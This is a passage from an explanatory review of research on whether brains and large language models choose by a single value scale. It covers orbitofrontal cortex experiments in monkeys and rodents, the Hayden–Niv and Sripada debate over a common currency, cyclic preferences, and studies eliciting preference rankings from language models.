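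At about 125 microamps, this bias disappeared and the monkeys' choices became noisier, but only when the current came on during the second of two offers. The monkeys could compare the juices only after seeing both, so the current seemed to disturb the comparison. But a current this strong can also affect fibres leading to other areas, so the team tried 5 to 15 microamps in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. Choices became noisier in the 42 sessions with current during the second offer, but not in the 49 sessions with current during the first. The current did not change the exchange rate between the juices, the number of errors or the monkeys' response times.

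Oddly, the weakest current made choices noisier, but the intermediate currents did not. The team suggests that weak current mainly excites inhibitory neurons, which are easier to activate, and so upsets the balance between excitation and inhibition needed to compare options, but they had no direct evidence for this. Still, the experiment shows that a chooser can become less consistent while the values of the options stay the same on average.

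Stronger currents also made the order of the offers matter more. Current during the first offer pushed choices towards the second, and current during the second pushed them towards the first. A bias of this kind made Pessiglione and Daunizeau's damaged network choose in cycles, but the monkeys could not have done so because each session used only two juices.

Stimulation shows that changing activity in OFC can change a choice. It can't establish that OFC is necessary for choosing, because the monkey might have chosen just as well with OFC switched off. WashU Medicine, part of the university where the team worked, nevertheless described the values in OFC as "a necessary part of making a choice".

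### Choosing with OFC switched off

Researchers have tested this in rats and mice, with conflicting results. They made neurons sensitive to light and then used light to silence them, a technique called *optogenetics*.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, offered mice sugar water on one side and plain water on the other. The smell on each side indicated the drink, and its strength indicated the amount. In all seven mice, silencing the lateral part of OFC with light made choices noisier. It also raised the exchange rate between the drinks in some sessions and lowered it in others. Many of the mice fell back on simpler habits, such as favouring one side or repeating their last choice. The light had no such effect in three mice whose neurons did not respond to it.

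Rats were affected much less. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate, shown as symbols on two touchscreens. Silencing medial OFC with light barely moved the average indifference point, from 1.649 to 1.65, and did not make choices noisier. The experiment could have detected a shift of about a tenth. The same inactivation did disrupt another task that depends on medial OFC, so the silencing was working. The group had already found that silencing lateral OFC, the part that Kuwabara and colleagues silenced in mice, had no effect.

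Kuwabara and colleagues argue that the earlier experiment may not have silenced lateral OFC thoroughly enough. It used a weaker method, and the rats did the choice task before the task that showed the inactivation worked, so the virus that made their neurons sensitive to light had less time to spread. This criticism is fair for the lateral experiment but less convincing for the medial one. Gardner and colleagues began that test seven or eight weeks after injecting the virus, and found no effect at the beginning, middle or end of the next eight weeks. The mouse experiment also has a weakness, because the virus had spread into areas that process smell, and the mice were choosing by smell. An analysis of where the virus had spread suggested that the effect came from lateral OFC, but it covered only five mice.

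### A map of the task

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, propose that OFC holds a map of the task, such as which cue leads to which food and what stage the animal has reached. Animals can use the map to work out values, but it is not itself a scale of value. They argue that if the main job of OFC were to supply values, silencing it should disrupt every choice based on value and leave other behaviour alone. They review evidence against both predictions. Rats keep making familiar choices with OFC silenced, and they need OFC for some kinds of learning that depend on which food is coming, not on how good it is.

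The map would matter most when an animal has to revise a value without having experienced the new one. Schoenbaum's group tested this by feeding rats one kind of pellet before they made their choices. This normally changed how the rats traded that pellet against others, by an amount that depended on how much they had preferred it. With lateral OFC silenced, the change no longer depended on their preferences, though their established choices were unaffected. In another experiment, the group offered rats new pairings of familiar pellets, and rats with OFC silenced took longer to settle on a stable preference.

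People with ventromedial damage have a similar difficulty. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* reports that after eating their fill of a food, they rated it as less pleasant, as other people did, but kept choosing the action that earned it. They had learned normally which action earned which food. In monkeys, *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* reports that the effect of silencing OFC depends on which of two neighbouring parts is silenced, and on whether this happens before or after the monkeys have eaten their fill of a food.

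These results support the idea that OFC is needed to work out a value, and less needed to repeat a familiar choice. They don't rule out a value signal in OFC, because an animal that uses a map to work out how good a food is now must still arrive at a value, and Padoa-Schioppa's recordings suggest that this value could appear there.

### Reconciling the experiments

Stimulating OFC can change choices even when inactivating it does not, and these results need not conflict. Other areas may be able to guide a familiar choice when OFC is inactivated, yet still respond to a false signal from OFC when it is stimulated. Stimulating OFC in the same well-trained rats that choose normally without it would test this directly.

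Practice may explain part of the disagreement, since the rats had chosen between the same pellets many times. But it can't explain all of it, because the mice had typically trained for about four weeks and always had the same two drinks. Species, the strength of the inactivation and the mice's reliance on smell could also matter. Silencing OFC by the same method in both species, with both familiar and new pairs of options, would help separate these possibilities.

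None of these animal experiments used options designed, like Tversky's gambles, to produce cycles. If OFC supplies a total value for each option, while other areas compare attributes and give large differences extra weight, then silencing OFC in an animal that sometimes chooses in a cycle should make the cycles more regular. If OFC itself compares the attributes, as Perkins and Rich think, silencing it should weaken the cycles and leave mostly noise.

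## The dispute over whether the brain represents value at all

Rats keep choosing familiar foods when their OFC is silenced, which casts doubt on whether OFC supplies the values behind those choices. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) raises a broader doubt by arguing that the brain can work out values when it has to but usually chooses without them. By value, Hayden and Niv mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and does not change with the alternatives.

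Sripada, who defends the common currency, answers with three distinctions. A brain could use a currency while it decides, or only while it learns. It could use one to compare options, or to compare ways of choosing between them. And a utility function that summarises someone's choices differs from a quantity in the brain that causes those choices.

### Value inferred from choices

Hayden and Niv begin with the economists' practice of treating people *as if* they were maximising something. They borrow an example from the economist Milton Friedman, in which a good billiards player plays as if he had worked out the geometry, although he has not. They argue that neuroeconomists treated this "as if" description as a fact about the brain without testing it first.

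Hayden and Niv also doubt that utility describes choices well. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected winnings (half of $1, a quarter of $2, an eighth of $4), so the total is infinite. Yet people will not pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli's explanation was that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Hayden and Niv argue that, to fit this game, utility would have to level off too fast to fit people's other choices, and that simple rules of thumb fit the game better.

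Repeatable choices do not guarantee that there is a value to infer. Hayden and Niv point out that a fixed rule can reliably produce a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Sripada can accept all of this, because a cycle of choices rules out only a utility function, not a value quantity in the brain. But if choices can't show that the quantity exists, its defenders need evidence of it from the brain itself.

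### Signals that might be something else

Importance, surprise and confidence can all be mistaken for value in a brain scan. Hayden and Niv add a less obvious confound, the identity of the goods. Most experiments with monkeys use only a few juices. If each neuron simply responded more to some juices than to others, in a random order, then with three juices, two of the six possible orders would run from worst to best or from best to worst. A third of the cells would therefore seem to follow value by chance. This explanation works less well for Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's chosen value cells, which responded alike to different amounts of different juices that the monkey valued equally.

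Honeybees show how a signal can correlate with value even if no individual has worked out an option's total. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect sites that differ in about 20 ways. Each scout checks only three or four of these, inaccurately, and signals a verdict to the other bees. Scouts for different sites then compete for followers until one site wins. The scouts' signals would correlate with the quality of the sites. A defender of the common currency could reply that a scout's signal is a crude value, since it reduces several features to one strength, so the disagreement is partly about how complete a total has to be to count as a value.

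Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is that nobody can measure value independently of preference. Suppose researchers found neurons whose firing matched a monkey's inferred values perfectly. To show that the cells encode value and not preference, they would need cases where the two differ, but they infer value from preference. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". Some training methods, such as drawing people's attention to an item, change both their choices and their OFC activity without changing the item. Saying that the training raised the item's subjective value explains nothing if every change in choice counts as a change in value.

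Hayden and Niv propose testing whether the value signal adds up. If one picture promises a monkey 0.1 ml of juice and a second picture promises another 0.1 ml, the two together should produce the same response as a third picture that promises 0.2 ml. The combination has to be new, so that the monkey can't have learned it as a separate item. In 2021 they knew of no such experiment. Even people's bids don't always add up, since Cross and colleagues' volunteers offered less for a pair of items than the total they offered for the two separately. It would therefore be fairer to compare the pair with a single offer that the monkey treats as equal to it.

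Sripada replies to four criticisms of the common currency, but not to this one. He counts the imaging results as support, partly because activity in the value regions predicts the rates at which people trade one good for another. A code for identity alone would not predict those rates, but a signal that followed preference would.

### Shortcuts, and how people pick them

The employer in Tversky's example, who ignored small differences in IQ and chose by experience instead, was using something close to the *priority heuristic*. This rule reproduces many well-known departures from expected utility, including some cyclic preferences, without computing a total value for any option. Hayden and Niv conclude that theories of choice do not need total values.

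Sripada concedes that a person following such a rule does not calculate a total value for each option, but asks how the person came to use that rule. People use different shortcuts for different problems. They tend to look at only one or two attributes when those are enough to decide, and come closer to a full calculation when many attributes count. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed that people learn the value of each strategy for each kind of problem, meaning its accuracy minus the time it takes. Sripada reports that their model did better than three simpler ones in four learning tasks. He calls this value a *meta-level* currency because it applies to ways of choosing, not to the options themselves.

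*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, by the psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown, gives another reason for shortcuts. Suppose a university must choose between a researcher with a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4, and another with scores of 40 and 7. Walasek and Brown think research and teaching have no shared scale, so the university can't say whether 22 more citation points outweigh 3 more teaching points. It can decide by research alone, by teaching alone, or by counting the criteria on which each candidate wins.

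Counting wins can produce cycles. Walasek and Brown show this with three flats ranked on location, rent and size, which form the same kind of cycle as Nurmi's universities. They connect this to a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow, with the attributes in one person's choice taking the place of the voters. Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more options always gives a consistent group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as that no voter is a dictator and that a third option never changes how two others compare.

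The theorem applies only if the chooser has nothing but rankings, and anyone who can judge *how much* better one flat's location is than another's can avoid it. Walasek and Brown also have trouble explaining how a chooser decides which attribute to consider first, since that seems to need a common scale, which they deny exists. They accept that the order must come from somewhere else.

The two explanations could be tested against each other by making the full calculation effortless. People should then drop their shortcuts if they use them to save effort, as Sripada's account implies, but keep them if they use them because no common scale exists.

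### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward which actions to take. Some methods learn a value for each action and choose the action with the highest value. Hayden and Niv are more interested in the other methods, which directly adjust the agent's tendency to take each action.

In the *actor-critic* method, a "critic" learns how much reward to expect in a given situation, and an "actor" becomes more likely to repeat whatever turns out better than expected. Suppose four buttons deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to press them, so that it presses the third button every time. No policy would earn more juice, but those tendencies don't show that the second button is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

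One of Sripada's two replies is that the learned tendencies do carry information about value, because they indicate which actions bring the most of it. This reply is weak by his own standard, because he requires a currency to represent how much better one option is than another.

His other reply is much stronger. A *policy gradient* method, which also adjusts tendencies directly, needs a measure of how good each outcome was. Suppose an animal takes actions A and B equally often, then tries A and gets a reward of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the standard formula raises the weight on A by 0.1 × 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 and lowers the weight on B by the same amount. A reward of 6 would have doubled both changes. For food and safety both to change these weights, they need a common scale. So the method uses a common currency in the *learning phase*, though not in the *decision phase*, when the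 animal acts.

In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) also argue that such methods need value to learn but not to act. The quantity that drives learning must include later rewards as well as the immediate one. This is hard to see in many laboratory tasks, because each choice brings a single reward and has no later consequences.

But Fox and Loewenstein draw a conclusion that fits less well with Sripada's view. Value appears in all these methods because they all solve the same problem, maximising total expected reward, which is already stated in terms of value. Modelling an animal this way therefore assumes value from the start. People and animals often violate the assumptions behind the standard problem, for example by caring about risk or discounting delays unevenly, and value in its classical sense then no longer exists. Fox and Loewenstein would rather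 ask what kind of value, if any, an animal's behaviour implies.

Learning from a single scale of reward does not prevent cycles either. Suppose three juices are equally good and an animal learns a separate set of tendencies for each pair. Hayden and Niv note that the actor eventually settles on one of two equally good actions. If it settles at random, there are eight possible outcomes across the three pairs, and two are cycles. A quarter of such animals would then choose in a cycle indefinitely, and would lose no reward by doing so because the juices are equally good. An animal that learned one tendency per juice and used it in every pair would never do this.

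Hayden and Niv's best behavioural evidence for direct learning comes from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. Given a choice between the worse of the winning pair and the better of the losing pair, they tended to take the one from the losing pair. A learned tendency to choose that option would explain the mistake, because it had been the better of its pair. The brain could also have assigned the option a value and rescaled it to the other options around it. Palminteri and colleagues described the effect in terms of value in the title of their paper, *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*.

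### Sripada on irrational choice

Sripada's section on irrational choice covers preferences that change with context, and its main example is the *similarity effect*. Suppose employers split evenly between candidate A, who has a good personality but a poor work ethic, and candidate B, who has the opposite traits. When a third candidate much like A joins the list, A's share falls by about half while B's hardly changes. Walasek and Brown think a common currency can't easily explain this, because it fixes how much of one attribute makes up for another.

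Sripada's answer uses multi-attribute decision field theory. In this model, attention moves at random between the attributes, and preference for each option rises or falls according to how it compares with the others on the current attribute. The first option to reach a threshold is chosen. Only B gains while attention is on work ethic, but A and the newcomer both gain while it is on personality, so they split the wins that personality produces.

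This explains the similarity effect well, but so does assuming that the chooser computes no totals and decides by personality half the time and by work ethic the other half.

The section does not discuss cycles or transitivity, and the explanation does not automatically extend to them. With only two options, the average gain in the model is a weighted sum of the differences, where each attribute's weight is the share of time that attention spends on it. If those shares are the same for every pair, the majority choices are transitive, as they are for an employer who subtracts line by line.

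The model can produce steady cycles only if attention depends on which two options are being compared, as it might with salty and fatty snacks. Sripada's account allows this, but Hayden and Niv's definition of value excludes it.

### Sensible shortcuts that go in a circle

Sripada's meta-level currency can also produce a cycle. For example, a flat-hunter who scores flats on location and size could quickly take the one with the better location, or add up both scores, which is slower and takes effort worth 1.5 points. Flat A scores 6 for location and 4 for size, B scores 5 and 6, and C scores 4 and 8, so the totals are 10, 11 and 12. The flat-hunter has learned from past searches that adding up gains about one point when the location scores differ by one point, and about two points when they differ by two.

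| Pair | Better location | Higher total | Gain from adding up, minus effort | Method | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | A | B | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Location only | A |
| B or C | B | C | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Location only | B |
| A or C | A | C | 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 | Add up | C |

The flat-hunter chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each method's ranking is transitive, and the flat-hunter always picks the method worth more, but the choices form a cycle because that method changes with the pair. Sripada can truthfully say that value governs the whole process, but no single set of values for the flats could predict these choices.

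This cycle depends on the stakes. If the lease ran for two years instead of one, every gain would double, adding up would be worthwhile for all three pairs, and the flat-hunter would rank the flats C, B, A. If the lease ran for six months, adding up would never be worthwhile, and the ranking would be A, B, C. Tversky's employer follows a fixed rule and would keep choosing in a circle whatever the length of the contract.

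### Planning, habit and reflex

Many neuroscientists think several systems guide action. A planning system works out what each action will lead to, a habit system stores how well actions have turned out before, and a reflex system makes us approach pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones. The online post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* quotes an account in which these systems can choose differently even when they share a utility function, because the habit system's stored values may be out of date.

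Each of these systems could serve as an evaluator, and together they could produce a cycle. Suppose someone normally likes crisps more than nuts and nuts more than raisins, and chooses between familiar pairs by habit. After a large bag of crisps, they would enjoy raisins more than crisps. They rarely choose between crisps and raisins, so they think about it and take the raisins. Out of habit, they still take crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins. The cycle should disappear once they think about all three pairs, or once their appetite for crisps returns.

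When the brain's decision systems disagree, something has to determine which one acts. In Sripada's example, a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a system that has learned only tendencies recommends B. The values and the recommendation are not in the same units, so they can't be compared directly. Sripada suggests that the brain instead compares how accurate, fast and effortful each system has been. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found evidence for this kind of comparison. Higher rewards made people plan more in a task where planning improved results, but not in one where it didn't. If people simply planned more whenever the stakes were high, they would have planned more in both tasks.

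*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* concludes that the brain probably does not use a single currency to arbitrate between its decision-making systems, though some of them may use one internally. Recordings in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* fit the idea of an internal currency. Two macaques made choices that usually led to one outcome and occasionally to another. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate, part of the striatum, encoded the values that a planner would give the options. In the caudate, those values flipped when a choice led to the less common outcome, which would not happen with a habit that simply credited the last action. This is evidence for option values during planning, which Hayden and Niv allow for, but it does not show that the brain uses them for routine choices.

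### Comparison at several levels

Hunt and Hayden, in *A distributed, hierarchical and recurrent framework for reward-based choice* (2017), propose that a choice emerges from similar computations repeated across many brain regions, in which groups of neurons inhibit one another until one group wins. They reject the idea that the brain values the options in one place, compares them in another and then acts. Perkins and colleagues describe a version in which options compete both on each attribute and as wholes, and both competitions influence the final decision. In that version, the macaque neurons that subtract one drink's sweetness from another's and the neurons that track a drink's total value would both be part of the process.

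*Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles* described a simulated network in which every layer carried signals that correlated with value, and later layers combined more of the attributes. No layer came before or after the calculation of value. Value signals throughout a real brain might therefore be a by-product of choosing this way, and a search for the one area that computes value could fail however good the recordings were.

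Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, describes evidence that valuation is spread across several brain regions. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of monkeys tend to encode the size of a payoff and lateral prefrontal neurons its probability, while neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex encode both, along with effort. Petracca also objects that most OFC experiments offer two goods side by side, whereas people outside the laboratory often have to search for and handle their options, which makes the value of a good hard to separate from the effort of reaching it.

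The distributed account could explain both why cycles occur and why they are rare. If attributes inhibit one another, the attribute on which the options differ most could suppress the others and get disproportionate weight, the kind of weighting that produces cycles. Competition between whole options would make cycles less likely. But a theory with adjustable competition at every level can fit almost any pattern of choices after the fact. It would be more convincing if it predicted when cycles should appear, for example that they should be rarer when people see all of one option before seeing the next.

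### Whether anything could refute the wider view

Sripada insists that the common-currency hypothesis is an empirical claim. It would be false in any domain where people choose by fixed responses to situations, or by rankings that don't record how much better one option is than another. The second possibility is easy to test. An experimenter can make one flat's location much better or only slightly better without changing how the flats rank. This difference should not affect the choices of someone who uses only rankings.

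But this test cannot distinguish comparing totals from adding up differences attribute by attribute, because Sripada's broad sense of "common currency" covers both. So even if eye movements between matching attributes and neurons that subtract one attribute from another are strong evidence against comparing totals, they cannot be evidence against his view.

The learning-phase version of the common-currency claim is the hardest to refute. Sripada maintains that all reinforcement learning uses a common currency, so on his reading nearly any animal that learns from reward will seem to confirm it. But the claim would be false for an animal if food and danger changed its tendencies through separate signals that were never combined on a common scale. An experimenter could test for this by pairing the same action with a little food and a mild threat, and checking whether a single learning signal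 reflects the balance between them.

Sripada would give up the whole view only if most of its parts failed, so a single experiment is unlikely to be decisive. But each part can fail separately. For example, people might use a common currency to learn and to pick their strategies, yet never work out what either option is worth when they choose.

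## Do language models choose by one ranking or several?

Researchers now also disagree about whether large language models compute a value for each option when they choose. These models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They also sometimes choose in cycles. They are easier to question than people or monkeys, because an experimenter can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without it having any record of its earlier answers. Even so, one group of researchers has concluded that a model's choices follow a single ranking, and another that they come from several.

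### How researchers elicit a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so they asked only about those likely to be most informative. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used 144 scenarios and asked about all 10,296 pairs.

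A model's answers can vary because it gives every possible next word a score and then draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. If the score for answering A is one point above the score for B, the model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this draw is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each score and picking the highest total. The experimenter therefore knows exactly how much noise this last step adds and can remove it by setting the temperature to 0. The scores may still change with the wording of the question.

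To turn the choices into a ranking, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each event has a value that varies around an average:

p(A over B) = Φ[(average of A − average of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B)]

Φ is the normal curve's cumulative distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. Software adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted choice rates are as close as possible to the observed ones. The averages then give the ranking.

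Across 23 models, the fitted ranking predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of options formed a cycle, compared with 25% if choices were random. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026) questioned whether one ranking is enough to predict a language model's choices. They tested seven models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Two of the four tasks had correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should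 hit. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars.

Each task had 50 items, and Chawla and colleagues gave every model all 1,225 pairs. They used four wordings of each question, presented each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters. Some wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes.

They first tested whether the choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, as choices from one ranking with equal noise for every item must. For each of the 19,600 sets of three items, they measured how far the rate of choosing the first over the third fell below the higher of the other two rates. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 65%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

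Chance produces some shortfall even in a consistent chooser. To allow for this, the researchers simulated choosers whose choice rates depended only on the difference between two items' average win rates. The real models almost always had a larger shortfall than the simulated choosers. This was still true when the researchers analyzed one wording and one order at a time, so neither the mixture of wordings nor a habit of picking the first option could explain it.

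The excess was typically between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points for the moral dilemmas, depending on the model, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The 0.02-point excess is statistically significant only because there were so many choices.

### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In their model, the chooser draws one ranking at random for each choice, then either tosses a coin or follows that ranking's scores, more reliably when the scores are further apart.

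The *effective number of rankings* summarises each mixture and accounts for how often each ranking is used. Two rankings used equally often count as 2.0, but two used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4. In the table, the number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights, and an asterisk marks a fit that did not settle reliably.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
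| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas. The model spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the estimate was 4.9 rankings, close to the maximum the analysis allowed. That estimate is hard to interpret because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

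Chawla and colleagues also analysed people's choices in the Moral Machine and found three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common one resembled Gemma 4 31B's, and the second protected law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. Many different people made these choices, so the mixture doesn't show that any one person switched between rankings.

A mixture of rankings has more adjustable numbers than a single ranking, so it will nearly always fit the data better. To test whether it also predicted better, the researchers hid all the choices for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture and the single ranking to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. They repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as the single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or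 absent for jokes and cities. Extra rankings did not always improve predictions, since the mixture had found at least two rankings for cities in four of the seven language models.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model is a "parliament of thoughts". Models learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values, and later from the judgments of many human raters. On this view, a model contains many perspectives, and each answer is more like the result of a vote than the decision of one mind.

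### Other ways to fail the test

The table gives evidence against taking the failed test as a sign of several rankings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, yet the choices still broke strong transitivity more than the simulations did. Something other than switching between rankings must have caused these violations.

One possible explanation is that noise differs from item to item. The simulated choosers all had equal noise for every item, so the test can't rule out a single ranking in which the model is much less certain about some items than others. Uneven certainty is also why the employer who knew Cal only from a sketchy CV broke strong transitivity. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used allows noise to differ between items, but the single-ranking models that Chawla and colleagues compared with their mixture do not.

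DeepSeek-R1 14B had similar trouble with Denver, the 19th largest US city. Two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third, close to New York, but its main ranking put Denver 41st out of 50. Plural values can't explain a disagreement about how many people live in Denver. Chawla and colleagues call such cases "structured confusion" and apply the idea of plural values only to the moral dilemmas and jokes. But the same method produced the rankings in both kinds of task, so finding several rankings can't by itself show whether the cause is confusion or plural values.

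They also list two other explanations for intransitive choices, attribute comparison and correlated noise, but pursue only the idea of several rankings. Attribute comparison is a serious alternative explanation for the choices in the moral dilemmas, because the pedestrians differ in age, sex, profession and whether they are crossing legally. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Like Tversky's employer, a chooser could produce this cycle with one rule, by comparing the two men on profession and giving extra weight to a large difference in age.

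When noise is correlated, errors about similar items tend to go in the same direction, which makes those items easier to compare. This could explain why the prison inmates judged rectangles of similar shape more accurately. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish correlated noise from the use of several rankings.

The four wordings matter too, because the researchers fitted the mixture to choices pooled over all of them, although they had checked the strong-transitivity result separately for each. A model that judged jokes differently when cast as a comedian would add two rankings to the pool, much as Jim's advisor had a different ranking for each building she taught in.

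The triangle inequality would be a useful further check, because no mixture of rankings could explain the cycle if GPT-OSS 20B's rates for the athlete, the executive and the old woman exceeded the inequality's limit. Fitting two other models to the same held-out pairs would show whether the mixture is still the best explanation. One would use a single ranking with separate noise for each item, and the other would compare attributes.

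### One ranking that predicts 94% of choices

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reached a very different result with seven other models. They used four sets of outcomes. One set described saving some number of people of a given religion, another people of a given nationality, and another animals of a given species. The fourth consisted of political policies. They fitted one ranking to each model's choices in each set and tested it on pairs they had left out. The ranking predicted the model's choice correctly 94.4% of the time on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

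The choice of items explains some of this success. In the first three sets, each model's fitted values rose almost perfectly with the number saved, as they would for any chooser who usually prefers saving 60 pandas to saving one. Policies have no such number, yet the ranking still predicted 92.1% of the choices between them. But two options picked at random from a ranking of 150 are about 50 places apart, so most of the held-out pairs were probably easy, unlike the choices between Tversky's closely spaced gambles.

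The scoring method also affects the result. Zhou and Ackerman counted a prediction as correct if it named the option the model favoured, however often the model chose it. By that standard, a single ranking would score 100% on the choices of the employer who was unsure about Cal, even though the rates break strong transitivity by 18 percentage points. They also set the temperature to 0, which removes the random draw that makes a model answer the same question differently. Chawla and colleagues left each model at its default temperature and judged predictions by how close they came to the actual choice rates.

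Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the rankings affected anything besides the models' choices. They told models to enter a competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures or translations. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

In more than half the pairs, the judges could not tell which text was better. In the rest, the text written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the model was urged to make its best effort, the urged version won 76.8% of the time. The model wrote worse for a harmful cause, and it wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 people than for a competition with nothing at stake.

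The models may have given little weight to an imaginary sponsor's promise, while training had taught them to follow direct instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the rankings are meaningless, but it does show that a ranking can summarise one kind of choice very accurately without driving behaviour elsewhere. Sripada distinguishes utility as a summary of choices from value as a mechanism, and the 94% figure is evidence only for utility.

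### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. All 12 models preferred portfolios with higher returns and lower risk. When a model ranked A over B and B over C, it also ranked A over C in 85.7% to 100% of the trios tested.

The same models did poorly on two other tests. When the researchers gave them identical portfolios labelled A and B, several almost always picked the same label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others often changed how strongly a model preferred A to B. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of the options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. Because weak transitivity depends only on the order and strong transitivity also depends on strength, a model can easily pass the weak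 test and fail the strong one.

The results for portfolios may not carry over to other items, because expected return and risk are two numbers that are easy to combine. A simple formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return explained most of the variation in the models' scores. Gemma 4 31B, one of the 12 models, ordered its choices consistently in 96.8% of trios. In Chawla and colleagues' experiment, one ranking was enough to describe its choices about cities, half-lives and moral dilemmas, but its choices about jokes required about three. The number of rankings a model seems to have therefore depends on what it is choosing between.

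Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found the same mismatch within a single experiment. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ranging from least to most desirable, and had the models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent chooser should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same statement. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series passed this test on average, although the models put the seven versions in the right order 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly.

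Ajavi and colleagues also used a version's position in its series to predict choices they had held back. Given one trial in which the model chose the version and one in which it did not, their prediction gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with about 66% when they shuffled the positions.

The 59.5% figure understates how consistent the models are, because one small dip among seven rates is enough to fail a series. The test can also overstate consistency, because a series in which the rate never changes will pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but on average its choices barely changed between the worst and best versions.

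### When the question creates the preference

Forcing a model to answer A or B can produce a ranking that another format would not. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across countries when it could give a neutral answer, but that a ranking of countries appeared when this option was removed.

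*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models with the extra answers "equal preference" and "depends". When asked about their preferences in general terms, the models gave one of these two answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A model may have a preference and still answer neutrally, since its training may discourage it from taking sides. But if a model is close to indifferent, small effects of wording can decide a forced choice, and the results may look as if they came from several rankings.

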